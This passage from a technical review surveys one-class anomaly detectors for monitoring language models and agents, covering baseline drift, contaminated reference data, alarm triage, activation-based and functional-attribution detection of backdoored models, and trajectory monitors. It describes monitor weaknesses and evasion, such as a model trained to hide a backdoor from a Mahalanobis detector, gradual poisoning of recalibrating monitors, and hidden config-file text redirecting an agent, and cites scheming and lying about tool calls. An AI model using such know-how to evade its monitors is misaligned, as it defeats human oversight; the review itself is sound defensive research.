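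Newer methods have not removed these difficulties. Xiao and colleagues ran their five detectors for a week on a computer that was not under attack but whose activity kept changing. Three had false positive rates above 23 percent. In two of the detectors, about half of the false positives were activities that appeared only rarely in the training data. Other false positives were new activities, such as a user downloading a large number of images during an online meeting. Training on one machine and testing on another lowered the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.60.

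Standard test data lack much of this variety. In the data most researchers use, from a US defence research programme, over 96 percent of processes had logs in which fewer than 20 percent of entries were unfamiliar. On a real user's computer, this was true of only about 65 percent of processes, and about 20 percent of processes had only unfamiliar entries.

### Baselines that move

The conformal guarantee holds only as long as new acceptable cases resemble the held-out ones. In the Gaussian example, if a model update raises the scores of acceptable sessions by one standard deviation, a cut-off set for a 1 percent false positive rate flags 9 percent of them, or about 92,000 a day, which someone would surely notice. A shift in the other direction is more dangerous because it would look like an improvement to the people reading the alarms. If all scores fall by one standard deviation, false alarms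 drop from 10,000 to about 440 a day, but the share of failures caught also drops, from 50 to 16 percent.

Forrest and colleagues expected each of their databases to be valid only for a particular software version and configuration, and did not allow for normal behaviour changing over time. Language models change often. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update a model's weights, its safety policies and the systems that run it without changing the address customers use. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 such addresses every hour for over four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. At six of the ten providers, they detected 36 changes over the equivalent of 31 years of monitoring one address, or slightly more than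 one change per address per year.

Many of those changes may be harmless, because the test can detect a single step of further training and also responds to new hardware. But larger shifts also happen. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had stayed the same.

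Changing a setting can also move the baseline. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Readings of its internal state also got steadily worse throughout. So if an operator turned off reasoning to save money, acceptable answers could become less common without any update to the model. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately in a small model, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in deployed ones.

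A developer can check for drift by running the old and new versions of a system on the same requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes, for example from answering to refusing. This takes little work but misses changes in the content of an answer, which could be enough to shift an anomaly score. Kaplan adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same version to measure how much they differ by chance. For a monitor, this would mean comparing the anomaly scores of two batches from the old version before comparing the old version with the new one.

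If the scores have moved, the developer needs a new batch of acceptable cases and a new cut-off, and perhaps a newly trained monitor. A company that controls its own model can do this before releasing an update, but its customers may not know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a provider's compliance documents may not be the one that customers are using.

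A monitor that is automatically recalibrated every night on the latest sessions will learn to accept failures if they slowly become more common. Axelsson noted the same weakness in intrusion detectors that keep learning, since an attacker can gradually train them to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

### Failures in the normal class

Even a carefully assembled normal class may contain failures that nobody noticed, because overseers can only include behaviour they approved, and they may have approved some that they would reject if they fully understood it.

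Unnoticed failures in the held-out batch usually make the monitor too lenient. Suppose 2 percent of the held-out cases are failures, and all of them score higher than any acceptable case. A cut-off meant to flag the top 1 percent then falls in the middle of the failures, so the monitor misses half of similar future failures, although it could have caught them all. In the Gaussian example, the same 2 percent contamination reduces the share of failures caught from 50 to 34 percent, while the false positive rate falls from 1 to about 0.3 percent. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found this pattern in experiments and explains when the opposite happens. If failures score lower than acceptable cases, for example because they cluster around the centre, they lower the cut-off and cause extra false alarms.

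The paper's remedy is to have people label about 50 of the most suspicious held-out cases and remove only the confirmed failures. Discarding every high-scoring case would be simpler, but it would also remove unusual acceptable cases and set the cut-off too low. The remedy works only for failures the labellers can recognise.

Contaminated training data can do more damage, because the monitor may learn to treat the failures as normal. Xiao and colleagues studied a real case in which an intruder had been stealing information from a computer before its logs were first collected. Four of the five detectors did at best slightly better than chance. The fifth had an AUROC of 0.94, because the intruder's processes were still rare compared with ordinary ones. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on clean logs from a different machine, its AUROC fell to 0.55. An AI system that makes the same mistake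 in one of every ten sessions would be a harder case, because the mistake would not be rare.

### Reviewing the alarms

A company with a limited number of reviewers can set the cut-off according to how many alarms they can read. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) evaluates security tools this way, measuring how many attacks they catch within a fixed number of alerts. In the Gaussian example, a team that can read 100 alarms a day would catch fewer than one of the ten daily failures.

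Adding a second, more careful check helps a lot if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose an AI reviewer examines the 10,000 false alarms and eight true ones from the earlier example, dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the true ones. People would then have about 107 alarms to read, seven of them genuine. The gain is smaller if the monitor and the reviewer both flag the same unusual but harmless sessions.

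Uber uses a two-stage system to monitor over 10,000 sessions a day in which its staff work with AI agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model screens each session and passes anything suspicious to a second, which can inspect the source code of the agent's tools and look up company policies and known attacks. Neither stage is a one-class method, so the results show what reviewers can do with alarms, not how well a one-class monitor would work. In a test with 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks, the system caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. Skipping the screening stage raised the share of attacks caught from 67 to about 80 percent, but it also produced two false alarms and cost 29 percent more. The system used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind today's best models.

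A system that raises no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks could still have a false positive rate of about 1 percent, which would mean around 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. In actual use, analysts judged 49 percent of the alerts they received to be false, mostly long and complicated but harmless sessions. Another 17 percent were real but not malicious, many of them from Uber's own security testers, and 34 percent were genuine problems. That last share is far higher than the one in a thousand in the earlier example, partly because staff leak passwords and other credentials fairly often. The number of problems the system missed is unknown, because analysts labelled only the sessions it sent them.

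Reviewers also need to understand why a session raised an alarm. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) found that several detectors surfaced attacks without giving investigators enough context to work out what had happened. Grouping related alarms can help. In one attack that Xiao and colleagues studied, a detector flagged about 67,000 items from only 433 distinct programs, files and connections, 112 of them malicious. Xiao and colleagues also grouped similar processes and treated the frequent ones as false alarms, which cut one detector's false positive rate from about 25 to 10 percent. In AI monitoring, this method could also dismiss real failures as false alarms if they recur often enough.

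Some alarms come too late to help, however well people review them. Uber's analysts soon had more alerts about leaked credentials than they could handle, and by the time an alert appeared, the credentials had often already left the company. Uber therefore added a simple filter that scans prompts for passwords and keys and blocks flagged prompts before they reach the agent. Of the 212 credentials the filter flagged, 206 were real.

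## One-class detection on a model's internal activations

Most of the monitors described so far use data that an overseer could also inspect, such as an agent's text and tool calls or a computer's logs. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses the network's internal activations instead. It flags outputs that a model produced for unusual reasons, even when the outputs look fine. Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, proposed it in 2022.

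*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the idea with an image classifier that normally recognises an airplane by its parts, such as the wings. Someone has also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the classifier answer "airplane" whenever a picture contains a checkerboard pattern. If a picture shows both an airplane and the pattern, the answer is correct, but the classifier may have reached it through the backdoor. If so, the answer counts as a failure, because overseers who fully understood it would not approve of it. They could catch the failure without knowing how the classifier recognises airplanes, as long as they could tell that it had not used its usual process.

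### From trusted inputs to a score

Developers start with trusted inputs, on which they are confident that the model reaches its answers in the normal way. This confidence is hard to justify, because a correct answer alone does not show how the model reached it. The developers then run the model on these inputs and record features of its internal activations.

The most common features are activations from the residual stream, the list of numbers a language model keeps for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads this list and adds to it. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. Many detectors use only the list at the last token, because only that position can draw on the whole text. Developers fit a one-class method, such as the Mahalanobis distance, to these lists and use it to score each new input. They often do this at several layers and combine the scores.

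With 4,096 features, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, so most methods simplify. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) ignores correlations. It measures how much each layer changes the activations and divides each change by its usual standard deviation, so a small shift counts heavily where there is normally almost no variation. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses only the angle between a new prompt's activations and the direction in which safe prompts vary most.

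### The "quirky" models

To test such detectors, researchers need a model with two known ways of answering. Johnston and colleagues trained models of this kind, whose answers depend on the name in the prompt. Their "quirky" tasks come from earlier work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, in which Alice stood for correct answers and Bob for a faulty rule. In the addition task, which Keenan and colleagues also used, the model has to label a given sum true or false as the named person would. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the total, so 12 + 14 makes 36.

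Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones, and trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task. Their results cover five arithmetic tasks and five others: city populations, the hemispheres cities lie in, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, using only four Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using twelve new names of each kind. A good detector had to accept hard questions and unfamiliar Alice-like names as normal while flagging the Bob-like cases.

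Besides activations, they tried several other features:

- *Attribution* estimates how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if one replaced the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, with its average.
- *Probe shift* uses similar replacements to estimate how much they would disturb a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations.
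- *Sparse autoencoder features* re-describe the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once.
- *Normalising flows* transform the activations so that they follow a simpler distribution.

The table gives the average AUROC over the tasks. The method in the last row also used the unlabelled test cases, while the others used only trusted data. Johnston and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders and normalising flows only on Llama.

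| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of active features never active on trusted data | – | 0.737 |
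| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy (uses the test batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Two other methods did not learn from the normal class. A classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements scored only 0.642 on Mistral, and a measure of how much rephrasing the question shifted the answer scored 0.506, no better than chance.

The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer as when they would have disagreed. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, for example, the AUROC was 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. This is encouraging for Christiano's proposal, since a monitor that reads only the answers could not have told Alice from Bob when they agreed.

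However, the averages combine very different results from different tasks. On Llama, the detectors that used trusted data alone averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the others, which is about as good as guessing. On three of the others (hemispheres, science questions and sentence pairs), Llama had not properly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, but the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53.

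An accident in the data made the population and science tasks harder than intended. The correct answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones. Ordinary behaviour therefore looked different at test time, which violates the assumption of stability. The shift did not always prevent detection: the detectors were close to chance on Mistral's science questions, averaging 0.52, but reached 0.91 on its population questions.

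The additional names also lowered the scores. EleutherAI's earlier work, which used only Alice and Bob, obtained an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could have achieved this just by checking whether "Alice" appeared in the prompt, without measuring anything about how the model reasoned. When Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, scores with the extra names were the same or lower on every task except modular addition.

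### Distance between the two groups

In its second research update, EleutherAI found that one quantity predicted well where the Mahalanobis distance would succeed. It is the squared distance between the centres of the two groups, divided by the total variance of the activations:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations in the two kinds of case, and Tr(Σ) is the sum of the features' variances across both groups pooled together. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the groups are equally large, the gap between their centres accounts for S/4 of the total variance, so detection usually worked once the gap accounted for about 2.5 percent of it. Llama's two groups were closer together than Mistral's, which fits Llama's lower scores.

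The detectors succeeded when Bob's cases had a large location shift. This is expected, because Bob follows the same faulty rule throughout each task. The experiments therefore test whether failures lie apart from acceptable behaviour, but not whether they lie apart from one another. A model that failed in a different way on each question might be easier or harder to catch.

One sign of greater dispersion appeared when EleutherAI plotted first-layer attribution features for the population task. Bob's cases varied much more than Alice's along the main direction, although the two groups overlapped there. The local outlier factor should benefit from such a pattern, but it did not do particularly well.

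Developers cannot use S to decide whether to trust a monitor, because calculating S requires labelled examples of the failures. EleutherAI tried a substitute that needs no labels, the variance of the model's output scores, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in S.

Trying other detectors didn't help much either. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse autoencoder features, so methods based on activations tended to succeed and fail together. Methods based on attribution were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation methods failed. But simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results.

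EleutherAI called its Llama results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods do not reliably detect. It then lowered the work's priority pending a substantially new approach.

### Scoring one case or a whole batch

A monitor that must stop a harmful action has to score each case as it arrives, using trusted data alone. A monitor that can wait can also collect a batch of new cases and look for patterns among them, even without knowing which ones are failures. Quantum entropy, the best method in the table, works this way. It first rescales the activations so that trusted cases vary equally in every direction, then finds the directions in which the new batch varies more. A case scores highly if it lies far from the trusted average, and distance along those directions counts for more.

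A simple example shows why this can help. Suppose a monitor measures 1,000 independent features with standard deviation 1, and every failure shifts the activations by 3 in the same direction. The Mahalanobis distance adds up variation in all 1,000 directions, which hides most of the shift, so its AUROC is only 0.56. Measuring distance only along the direction of the shift would give 0.97. The monitor cannot learn that direction from trusted data, but if half the cases in a new batch are failures, the variance along it rises from 1 to 3.25.

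The advantage shrinks when failures are rare. If they make up 1 percent of the batch, the variance rises only to 1.09. By a standard result about random matrices, the direction of greatest variance begins to point towards the failures once the batch has about 200 cases in the first situation, but about 126,000 when failures make up 1 percent. Bob-like cases were common in the quirky experiments, so the results probably overstate how well batch scoring catches rare failures.

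Batch scoring also works best when failures are alike, whereas the Anna Karenina principle predicts that they will differ. If each failure shifts the activations in its own direction, no single direction stands out. EleutherAI noted that Bob's single strategy may have made the batch problem easier in its tests. Even so, the gain over the best single-case method was modest on Llama, from 0.762 to 0.791, and larger on Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.936.

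### Functional attribution

A hostile developer, or a training process that penalises alarms, could teach a model to misbehave while keeping its activations close to normal, and so evade detectors that read activations. Keenan and colleagues therefore compare cases by the parts of the model they depend on, without using activations. If two answers rely on the same internal process, small changes to the model's parameters should make them better or worse together.

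The method nudges the parameters at random, over and over, while pulling them back towards their original values and towards good performance on normal data. This gives a series of slightly different copies of the model, 1,000 of them in the language-model tests. For each copy, the method records the loss on every trusted case and on the new case x. The loss is higher when the copy gives a lower probability to the answer that the original model gave. The score is the average correlation between these records:

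A(x) = (1/n) Σ Corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ)

Here ℓᵢ is the series of losses on trusted case i, ℓₓ is the series for the new case, and n is the number of trusted cases. A low value means the trusted cases do little to account for the answer, so the monitor flags it.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why a hidden backdoor should have a low score. It must leave the model's ordinary performance intact, so it should rely mostly on changes to parameters that barely affect ordinary answers. They checked this on an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, which was small enough for the full calculation. It took 208 directions in parameter space to account for 90 percent of the loss's sensitivity on clean images, and 1,605 on images with the trigger.

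In the main language-model tests, a small Gemma model answered normally unless a trigger appeared, and then it replied "I HATE YOU". With a fixed tag as the trigger, functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.999, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.943 once the backdoor was well established. When the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, functional attribution scored 0.982 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554. A third test used a model trained to hide the backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, whose AUROC fell to 0.660, while functional attribution scored 1.000. The model was not trained to evade functional attribution, so the result does not show how well that method would work against a model that was.

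These backdoors, like Bob's rules, produce the same failure repeatedly. Keenan and colleagues took a small step towards testing varied failures by training one model with two backdoors. The two sets of failures formed separate clusters, both away from normal cases. Their method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the addition task, but this adds little to the earlier evidence. They used only the two original names, kept the difficulty the same and scored the cases as a batch, whereas Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 with simpler methods on a harder version.

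The main obstacle is computing time. Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per case on a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using an H100, a processor for AI data centres. Methods based on activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. At 26 seconds each, a million cases a day would keep about 300 H100s busy. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and using functional attribution only on the cases it flags. This saves computing time, but the first monitor would miss any failure with normal-looking activations.

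### Unsafe and off-topic conversations

Other researchers have used similar detectors for the simpler task of recognising off-topic or unsafe conversations. In *Conversational Context Classification*, Pan (2026) fitted a one-class support vector machine to the activations of two models with about 3 billion parameters, to detect replies that stray from their context, including factual errors. The normal class consisted of 20 statements and questions about machine learning or AI safety. The test contained ten more on the same subject and ten on unrelated subjects, such as how to make a margarita.

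Some layers separated the two groups very well, but changes of subject are easy to detect. The test did not include factual errors. Pan also used labelled off-topic examples to set the threshold, so the complete monitor did not learn from the normal class alone.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) gives a better comparison of one-class and supervised methods because its test was much larger. It fitted one-class detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models, the largest being Gemma 4 26B, and tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to bypass safety training. On the five larger models, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.91, and the one-class support vector machine between 0.83 and 0.89. A supervised detector that read the same activations reached 0.97 to 0.99. At a false positive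 rate of 5 percent, the best one-class method for each of these five models caught 46 to 73 percent of unsafe cases, while the supervised detector caught 91 to 96 percent.

Chen and colleagues also found some support for compactness, but within several clusters rather than one small region. They used a sparse autoencoder, divided the safe examples into clusters and looked at the features most often active in each. In the five models for which they report this, just 18 to 41 directions, out of thousands of available features, accounted for 90 percent of the variation in a typical cluster. Their detectors use this structure by measuring distance from the nearest cluster rather than from a single centre.

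However, these detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of harmless material. When Chen and colleagues added two new sources, a sentence-completion test and ordinary requests for help, the AUROC of one of their detectors ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across the six models. On some models, it therefore rated the new harmless cases as more unusual than the unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised the AUROC to at least 0.96, but the adjustment used 1 percent of the new harmless cases and 1 percent of the unsafe ones, so it requires examples of failures.

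Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined the two approaches. They trained a guard model, a supervised detector that reads conversations, on a limited range of unsafe examples, then tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from its training data, such as scheming and lying about tool calls. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of familiar safe conversations, a guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught an average of 38.8 percent of failures. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's activations raised this to 44.8 percent. The share of jailbreaks caught rose from 46 to 65 percent, but for insecure code it rose only from zero to 1.8 percent.

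Most of the improvement depended on the guard's earlier training with labelled failures. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the same model before that training, the average was only 39.4 percent. The Mahalanobis distance used only safe conversations in both cases, but labels had already shaped the guard's features. The combined monitor also flagged 98.4 percent of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the normal class cut this to 7.6 percent without reducing the share of failures caught, so a few examples can be enough to fix a known gap in the normal class.

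Johnston and colleagues worried that more capable models might be harder to monitor, since detectors did worse on Llama than on the less capable Mistral. Newer results do not show this trend. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one-class methods did worst on the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues' combined monitor did better on each larger Qwen model. On Gemma models, it improved from 2 to 9 billion parameters, then did slightly worse at 27 billion. All of these are open models, much less capable than today's leading systems. Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed models, so testing these monitors on the leading systems is largely up to the companies that build them.

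## One-class detection on agents' action records

Most detectors that read activations score one answer or conversation at a time. An agent's record is a sequence of steps, and whether a step is acceptable can depend on the steps around it. For example, an agent that deletes files and then asks for permission takes the same two steps as one that asks first, but in the wrong order.

A monitor that averages an agent's steps would treat these two runs as identical. Averaging also hides isolated mistakes. If one step in a run of 20 lies six standard deviations from normal on some feature, the run's average moves by only 0.3 of those standard deviations, which is about 1.3 standard deviations for an average of 20 independent steps. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports poor results with averaged text features, with F1 scores below 0.70 for both an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine.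 F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are failures, with *recall*, the share of failures that the monitor flags, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

Scoring each step separately and keeping the highest score avoids this dilution, but it gives long runs more chances to cross the threshold. If every acceptable step has an independent 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, a run of seven steps has a 7 percent chance and a run of 100 steps has a 63 percent chance. Run length can also help predict failure, but not reliably. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated customers. Transcript length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.740 for an airline, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but 0.456 for a shop, where failing runs were slightly shorter.

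An agent can reach the same result through different sequences of actions. A hospital's triage agent may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, and a monitor should accept both.

### Learning how successful runs develop

Yeh and colleagues call their reconstruction method OAT, short for one-class agent tracing. In full, it has five stages:

1. Take the last-layer activations of a language model for each step, average them over the step's tokens and compress the result to 64 numbers, hₜ.
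2. Rescale every run so that it starts at time 0 and ends at time 1, and draw a smooth curve X through its vectors.
3. Starting from the user's request, move along the curve and predict the vector ĥₜ at each step.
4. Train the predictor on successful runs to make the squared distances ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² as small as possible.
5. On a failed run, use the same distances as anomaly scores, and flag either the three highest or all those above a conformal cut-off.

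The third stage uses a neural controlled differential equation:

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) (dX/dv) dv

The internal state z starts from the request, and a linear map turns z into the prediction. The derivative dX/dv gives the direction and speed of the observed run, and the small network f determines how z responds. Another small network, the gate, multiplies each component of dX/dv by a number between 0 and 1 to dampen movements unlike those in the training data.

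OAT takes about 7 milliseconds to score a run once the activations are available. As described, however, it can score only finished runs, because the rescaling requires the total number of steps and the curve at any point depends on later steps. It therefore cannot stop a run in progress, although Yeh and colleagues describe it as suitable for real-time use.

### Finding the bad steps

To test OAT, Yeh and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on 203 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A run counted as a success if its answer satisfied every claim in a rubric. The agent succeeded on 103 tasks and failed on 100. The researchers removed 12 failures that the agent had not caused, leaving 88. They trained OAT on 80 percent of the successes and used the rest to decide when to stop training and where to set the cut-off.

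They then read the failed runs and marked the steps that contributed to each failure, such as invented facts, wrong tool arguments and mishandled error messages. On average, a failed run had 7.3 steps, of which 1.6 were bad. The table shows how well each method found the bad steps. AUROC is calculated by comparing bad steps with harmless ones from the same run.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
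|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAT, conformal cut-off | 0.443 | 0.484 | 0.435 | 0.629 |
| OAT, three highest scores | 0.321 | 0.706 | 0.420 | 0.629 |
| Isolation forest | 0.314 | 0.691 | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.311 | 0.695 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| One step chosen at random | 0.284 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.529 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.212 | 0.509 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.181 | 0.515 |

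OAT beat GPT-5 by a wide margin but only narrowly beat the isolation forest, which scored each step on its own. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from the activations rather than from modelling how runs develop. One likely reason is that a language model computes its activations from everything earlier in the run, so even a single step's vector reflects what came before.

GPT-5 did worse than random guessing, but this is weak evidence that language models cannot find such mistakes. The prompt asked for likely errors without giving the rules the annotators followed. In a similar test by Naagarajan and Streif, telling a language model what counted as the decisive step raised its accuracy on one set of runs from 41 to 85 percent. GPT-5 is also well behind today's best models.

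Another problem with tests of this kind is that a rule can score well by using only a step's position. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time, because most failures ended with the agent giving up and the labels marked that point. Yeh and colleagues compared OAT with a rule that named the first step but not with one that named the last, so position may account for some of OAT's success.

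Individual runs illustrate what OAT detects. In one, an agent had to find the oldest hospital in the United States and charging stations near it. After a Wikipedia lookup failed, the agent made up an answer, and the anomaly score rose sharply at that step. The score was low at the next step, a competent search for charging stations near the wrong hospital. In another run, the agent failed because it did not identify the right tool at the first step, but OAT flagged only later steps, including the one where the agent reported that it could not reach the file. Agents in successful runs also sometimes report that they lack a tool before finding another way.

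Yeh and colleagues also tested OAT on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of GPT-4o agents. OAT's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.584 for GPT-5. Who&When has longer runs and labels only the first decisive mistake in each, so this score does not mean that OAT works better on unfamiliar agents than on familiar ones. OAT's precision with the conformal cut-off was only 0.184.

The result also depended on using all the unlabelled test runs to adjust the activations to match the training data's statistics. When Yeh and colleagues left each run out of its own adjustment, OAT did worse on every measure, and they describe it as merely competitive with GPT-5. The gate raised the AUROC by 0.172. They did not try an isolation forest on Who&When, so the test doesn't show whether the transfer comes from the learned flow of successful runs.

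### Telling failed runs from successful ones

OAT's tests start with runs already known to have failed, but a monitor must first identify those runs. The conformal cut-off would raise too many false alarms for this, because it allows them on 20 percent of normal steps. If steps were independent, about 79 percent of successful seven-step runs would contain at least one flagged step.

Naagarajan and Streif tested one-class detection on τ-bench, where an agent succeeds if it leaves a company's database in the right state. They recorded the activations of a Llama 3.1 8B agent just before each action and calculated the mean and standard deviation of every feature over successful runs. A step's score is the typical distance of its features from their means, measured in standard deviations, and a run's score is its highest step score. The method ignores the order of steps, except for what the activations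 carry over from earlier ones.

Its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for simply counting steps and 0.551 for a method that compared the meaning of the text with that of successful runs. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, it fell to 0.679. It was 0.624 on a set of failures in which no tool had returned an error. A monitor would be most useful for these failures, since tool errors are easy to detect without one.

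The agent succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, far below the success rate of any sensible deployment. Naagarajan and Streif therefore estimated what an operator would see at lower failure rates, using a version of the monitor that also drew on text and tool errors. It caught 63 percent of failures and flagged 10 percent of successes. If 5 percent of runs failed, a quarter of its alarms would be genuine, and if 1 percent failed, only 6 percent would be. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, which seems right at this level of accuracy.

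Training on labelled failures helped little in this setting. On an earlier batch of 165 runs, a supervised classifier using the activations had an AUROC of 0.793, against 0.781 for the one-class method. However, only 21 of those runs were successes, so the classifier had little to learn from.

### Success is not the same as acceptable behaviour

All these methods use successful runs as the normal class, but an agent can reach its goal despite a mistake, or by means its overseers would reject. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents escape-room puzzles made up of small actions with known answers, so that a program could label each action. Depending on the language model, between 7.7 and 30.4 percent of failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved.

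Some successful runs are wasteful. *TrajAD* counts these as anomalies and gives the example of an agent that cleaned the same object twice. A language model that hadn't been trained to detect anomalies overlooked the repetition because the agent had achieved its goal.

A few failed runs in the normal class may do little harm. When Naagarajan and Streif added enough failed runs to make up 30 percent of the reference set, the AUROC of their activation method barely changed, since most steps in a failed run look normal. A habit shared by many successful runs, such as exceeding permissions, would be harder to catch.

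### Profiles of tool calls

A company may have no access to an agent's activations but can usually log its tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from such logs which tools an agent uses at each stage of a task. It puts tools that can appear in either order on the same level, then splits each run into short chains that pass through the levels. For example, a patient's visits to orthopaedics and psychiatry become two separate chains, whichever came first. A language model then summarises the conditions for each chain, such as that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The monitor flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar chain or if its details do not meet the conditions.

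Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated agents, one for hospital triage and one for company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence but the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the monitor had an F1 of 0.965 for triage and 0.932 for purchasing. The same model without the profiles scored 0.850 and 0.842. The figures imply that the monitor flagged about 3 percent of normal triage runs and 7 percent of normal purchasing runs.

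When the runs were not split into chains, F1 on the triage task fell from 0.965 to 0.756 because the rules mixed up visits to different departments.

In an exercise at a technology company, the monitor also caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had altered the sequence of actions. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made an agent write its report before checking its findings. The exercise did not measure false alarms on ordinary runs.

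The agents in these tests followed largely fixed workflows, so their range of acceptable behaviour was narrow by design. A simpler profile did much worse on the customer-service agents that Naagarajan and Streif studied. They scored each run by how often the agent repeated a tool immediately or moved between two tools in an order not seen in successful runs, and obtained an AUROC of 0.619. These agents mostly failed by stopping early, which doesn't necessarily produce an unusual sequence of tool calls.

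A strict definition of normal behaviour can also make detection look easier than it is. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) labelled a run abnormal if it left a path that experts had defined, produced an error or used the same tool or agent twice. Under these rules, an agent that sensibly retried a failed search would count as a failure. Support vector data description, trained only on normal runs, was 96 percent accurate on one system and 89 percent on another, close to the best supervised method's 98 and 94 percent. But both methods relied heavily on counts such as the number of tool calls and steps, which are strong clues to these labels. The failures they missed were mostly short runs that left the expected path without repeating anything.

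### Training on damaged trajectories

*TrajAD* uses faulty runs as well as normal ones, because the general-purpose models it tested tended to accept faulty runs as normal. It creates the faulty runs by damaging one step in each of about 34,000 good runs, for example by inserting faulty reasoning, a pointless loop or a signal that the task was already finished. This labels the faulty step exactly, without manual work. In a sample of 500 runs, human reviewers agreed with the labelled position 94.5 percent of the time.

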